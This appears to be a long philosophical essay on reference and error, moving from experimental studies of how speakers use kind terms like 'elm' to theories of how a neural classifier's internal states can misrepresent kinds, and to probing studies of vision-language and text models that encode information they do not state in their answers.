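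Neither theory gives much support to the idea that Nora's own mistakes determine what she refers to. People generally associate salmon with the features that make the modified fish look like one. If "elm" has a superficial sense of the same sort, it covers trees that look like elms, and spruces don't. For Nora to have a superficial sense of "elm" that covers spruces, each speaker's errors would have to shape that speaker's own sense of the word, and the salmon experiment did not test whether they do.

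### The catoblepas

Devitt and Porter wanted to see how people use a kind term when they choose their own words. They hoped this would vindicate the causal-historical theory, which Devitt has long defended. In their story, adapted from Nichols and colleagues, biologists in the Middle Ages described an animal they called "catoblepas", like a bull but with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. Nothing fits this description, but historians have discovered that the biologists had seen wildebeests and misunderstood what they saw.

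The first 80 participants, recruited online, wrote down what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Devitt and Porter could classify 53 of the replies. Of those 53 participants, 30 (57%) treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 treated them as animals that had never existed, a split not significantly different from chance. One person wrote that they were really wildebeests, "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas".

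In the next experiment, new participants read the same story and judged a single statement. Of the 38 given the statement that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had falsely described, 34 (89%) agreed. Of the 40 given the statement that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 (82.5%) agreed. Average confidence in both groups was above 8 out of 10. When another 62 people judged both statements one after the other, half of them contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. A final 40 could choose either statement or both. Twenty-two chose only the first, 16 chose only the second, and two chose both.

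Devitt and Porter concluded that descriptions help determine the reference of some biological terms, but that their own test was faulty. Participants had never seen the word "catoblepas" before, so it had no established meaning in their language, and they had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. The same objection applies to "tyleritis" and to the earlier catoblepas study. Devitt and Porter suspect that stories about robots and distant planets have a related fault, because people find them too strange to judge reliably.

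The story also differs from Nora's because the early biologists introduced their word rather than borrowing it, so readers have to decide whether the biologists named the animals they saw or the creature they described. Marco Polo's unicorns raise a similar question. Nora, by contrast, got "elm" from people who were not wrong about elms in the way she is. Uncertainty about whether a word ever had a referent is therefore poor evidence about whether one speaker's word can lack the referent it has for everyone else.

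Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2020) collected both written statements and judgements of truth for five familiar terms, including "tiger" and "water". Their results, as Devitt and Porter report them, strongly supported Putnam's claim that a substance with the wrong deep structure doesn't count, however much it resembles the familiar samples. None of their participants contradicted themselves. They also tested the reverse case, a planet with plenty of H2O that is greenish and stays solid up to about 800°C. From the answers, they concluded that something must also share some of the familiar observable properties to count as water. In a further experiment, people's judgements changed gradually as the samples became less similar to the standard ones.

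Devitt and Porter reply that a green mineral could hardly have the same underlying nature as water, since that nature is supposed to explain why water is clear and liquid. They suggest using animals instead, because people can easily believe that a tiger raised in unusual conditions might look quite different. Their reply is reasonable, but the reverse case also differs from ordinary error. The question there is whether stuff that really lacks the familiar features is water, whereas Nora's elms have all the usual features of elms and only her beliefs about them are faulty.

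### How little do speakers know?

Some evidence supports Putnam's assumption that many people cannot tell common kinds apart. For *Why Conservationists Should Heed Pokémon* (2002), Andrew Balmford and colleagues showed British primary-school children pictures of common wild plants and animals, such as oak trees and badgers, and of characters from the card game Pokémon. Eight-year-olds identified about half of the wildlife and nearly 80% of the Pokémon. Adults may do better, and a child who cannot name a badger might still recognise one by sight and have forgotten what it is called.

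People may also know less about the meanings of words than they think. In *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, Jonathan Kominsky and Frank Keil (2014) asked people how many differences they could list between words with similar meanings, and then had them list the differences. Both adults and children overestimated how many they could list, and young children overestimated more. Kominsky and Keil think people mistake knowledge available from others for their own.

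This fits Putnam's division of linguistic labour, since people behave as if the difference between two kinds were settled even when they cannot say what it is. It also creates some difficulty for a description theorist who says Nora refers to elms by thinking of them as "the trees other people call 'elms'". Someone who believes she knows the difference between an elm and a beech may have no such thought, at least until a question exposes her ignorance. The theorist can answer that the description is tacit. Both studies support the premise that speakers are often ignorant, but neither measured reference, so it takes a further argument to show that these speakers' words still refer.

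### What judgements about cases are evidence of

Machery and colleagues think that philosophers have no good reason to prefer their own judgements. People who disagree with Kripke may be less likely to finish a philosophy degree, and those who stay may learn to give the expected answer. Devitt has replied that specialists in language are more reliable about reference, much as biologists are more reliable about echidnas. Machery (2012) tested this with the story about Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Among philosophers of language and semanticists, 86% gave Kripke's answer, compared with 77% of people with doctorates in unrelated fields and 69% of other language specialists, such as sociolinguists. So expertise in language does not push everyone towards the same answer, though the other language specialists do not usually study how names refer.

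Devitt and Porter would rather rely on how people use words than on anyone's opinion about reference. Ichikawa and colleagues take a milder view based on the study of grammar. Linguists ask people whether a sentence sounds right, but they also check how people speak, and many trust usage more when the two conflict. For example, many English speakers might reject "Whenever someone came into Bill's shop, he greeted them with a smile" because of something they read in a style guide, but still use similar sentences themselves.

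The comparison with grammar is helpful because reference depends on how people use words. If nearly everyone in a community kept applying "elm" to whatever best fitted their own beliefs, and never took anything back when corrected, Kripke's theory would be false of that community's word. Judgements about stories are indirect evidence of such habits. They are weak evidence when a small change in the question reverses the answer, as it did with catoblepas, and stronger when people give the same answer to several versions of the question. Even then, a judgement that Nora is talking about elms does not show why her word refers to them, because a causal theorist and a causal descriptivist would expect the same answer. It also cannot show what elms have in common. Braisby and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of psychological evidence could settle whether kinds have essences.

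Some philosophers use a theory of how words refer to draw conclusions about truth or about what exists. Mallon, Machery and colleagues, in *Against Arguments from Reference*, urge them to stop, because intuitions about reference vary between and within cultures. Ichikawa and colleagues reply that philosophers could still use the causal-historical theory in such arguments even if it were false of names in some languages. Judgements about Gödel vary, which is a reason to check how people use kind terms but not to think that Nora was talking about spruces.

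Devitt and Porter recommend testing familiar words in believable situations. They name "elm" and "aluminum" as words whose reference ordinary speakers may well borrow from experts. Researchers could ask people who think elms are conifers to write about elms, then show them what elms look like. They could then record whether people withdraw what they wrote or defend it as true of the trees they had in mind.

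## What makes a classifier's wrong answer a mistake about a kind?

Nora can take back what she said about elms when a botanist corrects her, but most computer systems that sort photographs of trees can't take back their answers. These systems are classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. Many classifiers are neural networks, made of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers train a network by adjusting the strengths of the connections between its units until its outputs fit a set of examples.

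Suppose a pattern of activity in a network tends to occur, or "fire", when a photograph shows an elm, and the system prints "elm" whenever it does. If this state also fires for many beeches, people will say the system has mistaken beeches for elms, which assumes that the state stands for elms alone. If it stood for elms and beeches alike, it would have been right every time it fired for a beech. Philosophers call a state that stands for something, and can do so correctly or incorrectly, an internal representation, and they call the incorrect cases misrepresentation.

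### Meaning a kind by sorting it

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meanings of their own, apart from the meanings people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which somebody who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. She can look up one string of characters and find others, but she never connects any of them to anything in the world.

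Harnad answered that symbols get their meaning from the system's capacity to sort the things they stand for. Some of the system's states would be "iconic", preserving the shapes that reach its sensors, so that it could compare one tree with another. Others would be "categorical", keeping only the features that elms share and set them apart from similar trees. Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning these features and connecting them with a name. Not every symbol would need its own sorting procedure. A system that could already pick out horses and stripes could treat "zebra" as "horse with stripes", and so recognise a zebra at first sight.

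Harnad's solution would explain how a classifier's "elm" differs from a dictionary entry. But it makes sorting elms the basis of meaning elms, so it is unclear whether a system that sorts them badly still means elms. Christiansen and Chater argued in *Symbol Grounding* (1993) that Harnad had renamed an old philosophical problem and that his solution inherited its difficulties. One is that a network's states reflect the structure of the numbers a programmer feeds into it, and someone could interpret those numbers as standing for something other than trees. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that connecting "elm" with a stored leaf shape connects one representation with another, and something still has to make the stored shape represent leaves.

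Christiansen and Chater's main objection concerns error, and it is easiest to see with figures.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose that engineers show the system 1,000 new photographs, 50 of which show elms.

| | State fires | State does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elms | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other trees | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

If firing means "elm", the system classifies 40 elms and 760 other trees correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. But only 40 of its 230 firings, or 17%, are correct.

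The state still tells us something about elms. Before we check it, the chance that a photograph shows an elm is 5%. The chance rises to 17.4% if the state fires and falls to 1.3% if it doesn't. Information theory measures this sort of help in bits, where one bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally likely. When the chance of "yes" is *p*, our uncertainty is

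*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Our uncertainty about whether a photograph shows an elm is *H*(0.05), or 0.286 bits, before we check the state. It averages 0.23 × *H*(0.174) + 0.77 × *H*(0.013), or 0.230 bits, afterward. The state therefore carries about 0.056 bits of information about whether the photograph shows an elm, roughly a fifth of what a perfect elm detector would carry.

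A system that always answered "not elm" would be right about 950 photographs, an accuracy of 95%, but it would carry no information about elms because its answer never varies. Accuracy can therefore be high just because elms are rare. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often the firings are correct. If half of the photographs showed elms, and the state fired for elms and other trees at the same rates as before, accuracy would still be 80%, but 80% of the firings would be correct instead of 17%, without any change inside the system.

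Accuracy also depends on what we take the state to mean. A state that fired for all 950 of the other trees and none of the elms would always be wrong if we read it as "elm" and never wrong if we read it as "not elm". On either reading, it would carry the full 0.286 bits about elms. So we can't use accuracy to determine what the state is about, because we have to decide that before we can calculate accuracy.

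### Elm, or elm or beech?

Information doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs show beeches, and the state fires for 160 of them. It then fires for the same share of elms and beeches, four out of five, but for only 30 of the other 750 trees. The table compares several things the state could mean.

| Possible meaning | Correct firings, out of 230 | Accuracy | Information carried |
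|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 40 (17%) | 80% | 0.056 bits |
| Beech | 160 (70%) | 89% | 0.291 bits |
| Elm or beech | 200 (87%) | 92% | 0.416 bits |
| Whatever makes the state fire | 230 (100%) | 100% | 0.778 bits |

The state carries information about all four. If its content were whatever it correlated with best, its content would be the item in the last row, and no firing could be a mistake.

Christiansen and Chater make this objection to Harnad with the example of someone who mistakes a pattern of shadows at night for a person. If a concept means whatever it correlates with, this person's concept meant something like *person or pattern of shadows* all along, and it applied correctly to the shadows. Likewise, every beech that triggers the "elm" state is evidence that the state means "elm or beech" and applies correctly to the beech. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the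 unwanted content joins two kinds with "or".

The problem matters for researchers who look inside trained networks to find out what the networks' states represent. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for these researchers, describes a hypothetical network with a state for horses that also fires for a cow at night. A researcher looking for a state that fires for all and only horses would not find one. The horse state might seem to have several meanings when it has only one and sometimes fires by mistake. The dialogue also grants that when a simple image classifier labels a raccoon a cat, we call this an error only because we already have a standard in mind. The theories that follow are attempts to find a standard that doesn't depend on us.

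### Does training settle the content?

Fred Dretske suggested in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a state gets its content while the system is learning. During that time the state has to correlate perfectly with elms. Afterwards it can fire for other things, and those firings are errors because the content is already fixed. The idea has some appeal for a classifier, since engineers usually separate training from use. They might adjust the network until the state fired for every elm in the training photographs and for nothing else.

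Christiansen and Chater reply that a finite set of examples fits many concepts. If the training photographs included no beeches, the state correlated just as perfectly with "elm or beech" as with "elm". Even if engineers added beeches labelled "not elm", the training might still fit "elm or hornbeam", or "elm in summer". None of the 1,000 new photographs was in the training set, so there are 2^1,000 ways of sorting them that agree with the training. The system's own sorting of the new photographs would select one of these, but if that sorting determined the state's content, the system would again make no mistakes.

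A defender of Dretske could count only categories that botanists recognise. That would rule out nearly all of the 2^1,000 sortings, but botanists also recognise the elm family, which includes zelkovas. If elms were the only members of that family in the training set, the state correlated with the whole family as well as it did with elms. The first people to use a word like "elm" faced the same difficulty, since every sample they pointed to belonged to several kinds.

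Buckner adds in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that animals and people make mistakes while they learn and go on improving for decades, so there may be no error-free period in which the content could be fixed. Classifiers often lack such a period too, because engineers usually stop training before a network gets every example right, and some of the labels are wrong. Dretske later relaxed the requirement of perfect correlation, but then the same state correlates to some degree with elms, beeches, broad-leaved trees and toothed leaves, and correlation alone can't determine which of these the state represents.

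Requiring a perfect correlation only in clear cases, such as sharp photographs taken in daylight, doesn't help much. Christiansen and Chater, following Jerry Fodor, object that nobody can say which cases are clear without first knowing what the concept is. Daylight is good for detecting people, but night would be better if the concept were *person or pattern of shadows*, because the shadows appear at night.

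### Does one response depend on the other?

Fodor proposed his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). People sometimes call a cow a horse on a dark night, but only because they call horses "horses". If they stopped applying the word to horses, they would have no reason to apply it to cows that look like horses. But someone who learned never to mistake a cow for a horse would still call horses "horses". Fodor concluded that "horse" means horse because the word's connection with cows depends on its connection with horses and not the other way round, a relation he called asymmetric dependence.

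To apply the theory to the classifier, we ask what would happen if one of its responses disappeared. Suppose the state fires for any oval leaf with a toothed edge and straight side veins. Both elms and beeches can have such leaves. If elms had looked different, the state would not have fired for them, but it would still have fired for beeches. Both responses depend on the leaf shape, and neither depends on the other. Fodor's theory therefore seems to imply that the state does not mean elms, but either means that sort of leaf or means nothing definite.

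Fodor meant his theory to concern how a system's present responses depend on one another, whatever their history. So the fact that the engineers trained the network to find elms does not make its response to beeches depend on elms in his sense. The engineers could also retrain the network to ignore beeches and still respond to elms, but that asymmetry would come from what the engineers want, so it would not show that the state means elm apart from their purposes.

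Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, gives a statistical answer. On his theory, of all the things causally connected with a state, the state is about the one it depends on most strongly across all the conditions in which the system might encounter them. A particular cat might trigger somebody's "dog" state in poor light. In that light the state depends most on the cat, but over all conditions it depends most on dogs, so the person has misrepresented the cat. Eliasmith doesn't accept "dog, or this cat in poor light" as a rival to "dog", because it makes no sense to ask how strongly a state depends on something in poor light across all conditions.

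Whether the classifier's state is about elms depends on when beeches trigger it. If beeches trigger it only in blurred or distant photographs, while elms trigger it in photographs of all sorts, the state could depend most on elms across all conditions. It would then be about elms, even if most of the photographs in one test were blurred pictures of beeches. But if beeches trigger the state as reliably as elms do in every light and at every distance, it depends more on elms and beeches together than on elms alone.

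Eliasmith accepts the corresponding result for people. Someone who can't tell dogs from cats and calls them all "dogs" is not misrepresenting cats by her own standard, but she is misrepresenting them socially, because other people's "dog" states depend most strongly on dogs. By this reasoning, a classifier that can never tell beeches from elms is wrong only by the standard of people who can. Burge similarly holds that Alf was mistaken to apply "arthritis" to his thigh because of how his community used the word. But Alf accepted his doctor's correction, while nothing in the classifier makes botanists' usage the standard for its answers. Eliasmith leaves open how to decide whose standard is relevant.

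### What the state is for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Ruth Millikan, one of its founders, begins with biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help those animals survive or reproduce, so it isn't the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state can have the function of firing for elms and sometimes fail to perform it.

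Things can have a function that they don't usually perform. Most sperm never reach an egg, though that is what they are for. Eliasmith credits Millikan with pointing out that correct representations can be rarer than incorrect ones, and he regards this as a challenge to any theory that relies on statistics, including his own. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention animals that often react as though a predator were near when none is. A false alarm does such an animal little harm, but missing a real predator may be fatal, so natural selection can favour a signal that is usually wrong.

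The classifier could be in the same position. Suppose a town council uses it to decide which trees to inspect for a disease that kills elms. Each needless visit costs the council one unit of money, and each elm the classifier misses costs *c* units. On the 1,000 photographs, the classifier's mistakes cost 190 + 10*c*. The mistakes of a system that always answered "not elm" would cost 50*c*. The council should prefer the classifier if *c* is greater than 4.75, even though it is 80% accurate and the other system is 95% accurate. If the engineers kept this version of the network because it helped inspectors find elms, then firing for elms is plausibly the state's function, and the 190 firings for other trees are failures to perform it.

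The disjunction problem can return as a question about what exactly was selected. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets. Its ancestors survived because the things they snapped at were usually flies, usually food, and usually small, dark and moving. Biologists may not be able to say which of these the frog's state has the function of detecting. Millikan answers by looking at what the rest of the animal does with the state. The frog's stomach benefits from a small, dark thing only if it is food. Similarly, the council's inspectors benefit from being sent to elms, but not from being sent to trees whose leaves only look like elm leaves.

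Training complicates this answer because it compares the network's outputs with labels, not with trees. One could argue that the state's function is therefore to match the labels. If the people who labelled the training photographs sometimes put "elm" on a beech, training rewarded the network for repeating their mistake. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the engineers used the labels because most of them were right about the trees. This reply is convincing if only a few labels were wrong. If nearly all the trees labelled "elm" were beeches, it would be hard to say that training had selected the state for detecting elms.

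The state's function may also depend on the people who use the classifier. A label on a jar has the function of telling people what is inside, but only because people use it that way. If the classifier's state is about elms only because engineers and inspectors have a use for it, its meaning comes from them, whereas Harnad wanted to know how a symbol could have a meaning of its own. But the engineers didn't choose the pattern of activity or decide what it should stand for. The training procedure strengthened connections that helped the network separate elms from other trees, and it would have done so even if nobody had ever looked inside. In this respect the state gets its function more as a heart does than as a label does, though the engineers did choose what to train for.

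### Could the system discover its own mistakes?

Buckner thinks the frog shows that the past alone is not enough to settle what a representation is about. He quotes Fodor's remark that frogs are "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever", whereas a person who swats at what only looks like a fly can find out and do better next time. On Buckner's theory, a representation is therefore about whatever property it is systematically likely to track better in future as the system corrects its own errors, if it changes at all.

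Buckner describes a network that learns to correct its errors by predicting its own future inputs. Suppose its "duck" state fires for a plastic decoy. Based on earlier experience, the network predicts quacking and feathers. When it detects neither, it adjusts its connections, perhaps so that quacking will count for more in future. Detecting a failed prediction doesn't require knowing that the state is about ducks, so this account isn't circular. Not every adjustment counts as an improvement, because a bad one will lead to more failed predictions.

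A classifier could work in a similar way if it watched the same trees all year. After its "elm" state fired, it would predict flowers before the leaves in spring, and then small round seeds with papery wings. A beech would produce nuts in bristly husks instead. If the failed predictions would gradually lead the state to fire more for elms and less for beeches, Buckner's theory implies that the state is already about elms, even while only 17% of its firings are correct. The classifier need only have learned enough that the state is likely to end up tracking elms. A comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* similarly suggests that, when a cow is seen at night, the "horse" state is mistaken if it leads to the prediction that a torch would reveal a horse, but not if it leads only to the prediction of either a horse or a cow.

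The classifier with 1,000 photographs doesn't do any of this. It prints a label and makes no further predictions. Even during training, it learned from labels that people supplied, and Buckner sets aside such learning because someone else has already decided which things are elms. Once the engineers stop adjusting the network, it will go on labeling beeches as elms, as the frog goes on snapping at pellets. Buckner would not credit it with an ambitious content such as *elm*, though he allows that inflexible systems may have simpler contents, closer to how things look.

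This requirement is strict. If engineers let a system learn from its own predictions and then switched off its learning, its state would still fire for the same trees. But the state would no longer be on the way to tracking elms better, so it seems that it would stop being about elms. A defender of Millikan's view would say that the state keeps the function it acquired, just as a heart keeps its function after it stops beating. The capacity for self-correction is good evidence that a system's mistakes are mistakes by its own standard, but it may be too much to require of every state that represents a kind.

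### Two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière combine two of these ideas. They wrote mainly about language models, which learn from text, but their conditions apply to any system with internal states. As the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), puts it in slightly different words, a system's states are about things in the world if

1. the states stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to those things, and
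2. a history of selection has given the states the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this connection between a representation and what it represents "referential grounding", and distinguish it from four other things that people call "grounding", such as links between words and sensory images or between one word and another. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here, but denies that they have solved the problem.

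The "elm" state appears to meet the first condition. Elms affect the photographs, the photographs affect the network, and the state carries 0.056 bits about whether an elm is there. Whether it meets the second condition depends on why training produced it. If training produced the state because it carried information about elms, then it misrepresents when it fires for a beech. According to a note in the 2023 version, the system's accuracy is "irrelevant", provided that the system has a function that concerns the world. A system that always answers "not elm" fails the first condition, however well it scores, because its answer carries no information about elms.

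However, the first condition shouldn't require a state to carry the information at every moment. If someone smeared mud over the camera, the state might fire at random and carry no information about elms. If we want to say that the system is now getting elms wrong, it must be enough that the state carried the information when training selected it.

In a Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that even a model that receives images needs the right history of learning before its states can represent more than patterns of pixels. They also allow that the contents of a network's states may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. The "elm" state could have the function of detecting a group of trees that no botanist has named, if that group was what mattered to the network's success in training. The network would then be wrong about some trees, but perhaps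 not the 190 that the engineers counted as errors.

### How far the argument about speakers carries over

If Kripke and Putnam are right about speakers like Nora, being about a kind doesn't in general require sorting its members accurately. So we can't conclude that a classifier's state isn't about elms just because it fires for four times as many beeches as elms.

But a speaker's word gets its reference from something other than her ignorance or error. Nora borrowed the reference of her word from other people. The word on the classifier's screen may have borrowed its reference in the same way, but the state inside the classifier has not. That state needs its own connection with elms, and Dretske, Fodor, Millikan, Eliasmith and Buckner disagree about what that connection is.

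The community of settlers who taught "elm" by pointing to spruces, and ended up with a word for spruces, is a closer parallel than Nora. A classifier's training photographs have a role similar to the trees the settlers pointed to. If most of the trees labelled "elm" were beeches, the state may be about beeches. If the labels were right but the network learned to tell elms from other trees only roughly, the state's many firings for beeches give no such reason to think it is about beeches.

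Suppose three networks have exactly the same connections and fire for the same 230 photographs. Engineers trained the first to find elms and the second to find trees that a certain insect lives on, which it does on all elms and beeches and nothing else. The third came about by accident, when a faulty disk filled a file with random numbers. On a teleosemantic theory, the first network makes 190 false identifications and misses 10 elms, while the second makes 30 false identifications and misses 50 trees. The third makes no mistakes, because its state has no function and so isn't about anything. The first two networks resemble Putnam and his duplicate on Twin Earth, whose words differed in extension although the two men were the same inside.

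Some philosophers find the verdict on the third network hard to accept, since that network would be just as useful to the council as the first. A follower of Eliasmith could say that the network's state is about whatever it depends on most, regardless of how the state arose, and that might be elms and beeches together. But Kripke's and Putnam's arguments don't help to show that the state is about elms, because they explain how a word can keep its connection with a kind despite a speaker's errors, and the third network's state never had such a connection.

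## Can a system classify badly and still represent the kind inside?

A neural network that prints "beech" under most photographs of elms may still have an internal state that occurs for elms and not for beeches. The fault could lie in the step from that state to the printed word. Researchers look for such states with a probe, which is a small, separate classifier. They run the network on labelled photographs, record the activity in one of its layers, and train the probe to predict the labels from the recordings, without changing the network. Then they test the probe on recordings from new photographs.

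Many probes are linear. If a recording is a list of numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, a linear probe for elms computes

*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and answers "elm" if the total is above zero. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), people usually infer from a probe's success that the network has learned information relevant to the property. Neuroscientists use a similar method. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, they train classifiers on brain activity that known stimuli produced, and then use them to work out the stimulus from new activity.

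### Recognising a kind without naming it

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten vision language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. Such a model typically has a vision encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model that writes the reply, and a small "projector" that connects them. The table compares the accuracy of one of the ten models, LLaVA1.5-7B, with that of a linear probe on its last layer, for four collections of photographs.

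| Photographs | Written answers | Most probable name on a list | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 22.8% | 47.6% | 77.1% |
| Flowers102 | 5.9% | 26.8% | 96.2% |
| StanfordCars | 0.0% | 48.8% | 82.8% |
| Caltech101 | 47.1% | 85.6% | 97.3% |

The written answers make the model look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked what type of object was in the photograph and counted a reply as correct only if it contained the exact label, so "a flower" was wrong for a buttercup. For the middle column, they ignored the written reply and calculated which name on the list the model made most probable, adjusting for how probable each name was without the picture. The column shows their best results with this method, and the probe still did much better.

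Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to how often each name occurred in the data used to train the model to connect pictures with text. The model's accuracy was 82.7% for ImageNet categories whose names occurred more than 10,000 times and 3.0% for those whose names occurred fewer than ten times. The vision encoder's own accuracy did not vary with name frequency in this way. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the projector on labelled ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the model's written answers reached 85.7%.

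The vision encoder could already tell guinea pigs from other animals, and the language model had been trained on text containing the words "guinea pig", but little in training had connected the words to the images. Similarly, Loar's Paul had beliefs about "chats" and "cats" without realising they were the same animals. Nora's problem is different because she can't recognise elms at all.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that models can do worse than their own vision encoders on tasks that require no names. In one task, a model saw one dot on a picture and four dots on another, and had to say which of the four marked the matching point. Fu and colleagues also answered using the vision encoder alone, by choosing the dot where the encoder's output was most similar to its output at the first dot. When the pictures showed the same scene in different light or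 from a different angle, this direct method was right 81.9% of the time with an encoder called DINOv2. The whole model, with the same encoder, was right 17.0% of the time, although guessing would give 25%. When the task was to match parts of similar objects, such as the left legs of two animals, the direct method was right 53.6% of the time and the whole model 22.5%.

The direct method still worked on most of the model's later layers, so the information was not lost before the answer. Fu and colleagues found that retraining the language model usually helped more than retraining the projector or the encoder, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed to retrain only the projector. The tasks may explain the difference. Naming a guinea pig requires a connection between a pattern and a word, while matching the dots requires the language model to find two places in the pictures and compare them.

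### Newer models, and facts that never come out

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and later research has mostly tested models on shapes, surfaces and matching points rather than the names of kinds. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when probes find enough information for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B misjudged the slant and curvature of textured surfaces, although a linear probe could recover both from its vision encoder.

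The gap between internal states and answers varies widely between models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested models on Pascal VOC, which contains photographs of common things such as cats and bicycles. For BLIP-2, probes on the vision encoder scored 98.0%, but the model's written answers scored 38.0%. For LLaVA-1.5, the scores were 96.8% and 90.2%. The same study found that vision encoders are poor at capturing how things are arranged in a picture, so a wrong answer can also come from a poor internal state. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), models whose internal states supported better perception also tended to answer better. A low answer score is therefore some evidence of poor internal states, though it would be misleading for BLIP-2 on Pascal VOC.

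Text-only language models have a similar gap. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, to three models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it was missing. They then measured how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and called this fraction the model's knowledge relative to that method.

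For example, they asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma was most likely to write "BMW", and it gave the right answer a higher probability in only three of the eight pairs. A linear probe on its internal states scored the right answer higher in all eight.

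Across the three models, the probe's fraction was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based only on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned from its training that Volvo makes the bus.

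### Why a successful probe is not enough

The ImageNet probe is easier to doubt, because its training included labelled photographs of every category in the test. A photograph already contains all the information about elms that a network can extract from it. If researchers trained a large enough probe on the raw pixels, they would have built another tree classifier, and its success would not be evidence about the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly argues that a network's states contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, and concludes that probing for a property is no different in principle from learning to detect it.

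The usual precaution is to keep the probe simple. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of numbers the network has already computed, so if it succeeds, the network has put the information in a form that is easy to read. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a linear probe on the encoder's first step judged curvature correctly only 56.5% of the time, close to chance, so the later layers must have made most of the curvature information readable. Fu and colleagues avoided the problem in most of their tasks by comparing the encoder's numbers directly, without training a probe.

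Even a simple probe might memorise its training examples. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes this worry. Researchers test for it with "control tasks", in which they might give each word in a vocabulary a random label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe does as well with random labels as with real ones, its success is poor evidence about the network. The ImageNet probe did well on photographs outside its training set, so it had not just memorised its training examples. But it had learned from the labels which patterns went with "guinea pig", the connection that LLaVA lacked.

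A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a certain linguistic property was useless, and probes could still recover the property. In one artificial test, they recovered it even when it was distributed as random noise. A probe might likewise detect from a classifier's states whether the sky was cloudy in a photograph of an elm, even if the weather had no effect on the classifier's output.

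### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property. Applied to a classifier of trees, they are roughly as follows.

1. Information: the pattern carries information about whether the photograph shows an elm.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
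3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could misrepresent whether the photograph shows an elm.

A probe tests only the first of Harding's criteria. This is a problem for concluding from the ImageNet results that LLaVA represents guinea pigs but can't name them. If LLaVA fails to name them because it doesn't use the information, then by Harding's second criterion it doesn't represent guinea pigs for the purpose of naming them.

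The results give some reason to think that LLaVA does use the information, though not well. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 22.8% to 47.6% when Zhang and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to the names instead of its written answers, so the picture affected these probabilities more than the written answers showed. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when they suggested an answer to a model and asked whether it was true. The probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability that the model would write the answer itself, so a system may use information for one task that it fails to use for another.

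*Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that a general account of representation should not depend on the task in this way. *Use and usability* (2026) takes an intermediate position, distinguishing states that merely contain information, states that contain it in a usable form, and states that the system uses. A usable state must be able to influence later processing, so information that only an outside probe can reach may not count. If LLaVA's states encoded guinea pigs in a form that its later layers could use, they would meet the intermediate standard even when the model wrote "hamster".

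The third criterion has a critic too. Harding justifies it by saying that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* also attributes this reason to the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The critic replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention misrepresentation. This may be right if we only want to know whether a pattern represents something. But we can call the 190 firings for other trees mistakes only if we suppose that the pattern can misrepresent those trees.

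### Changing the state to see what happens

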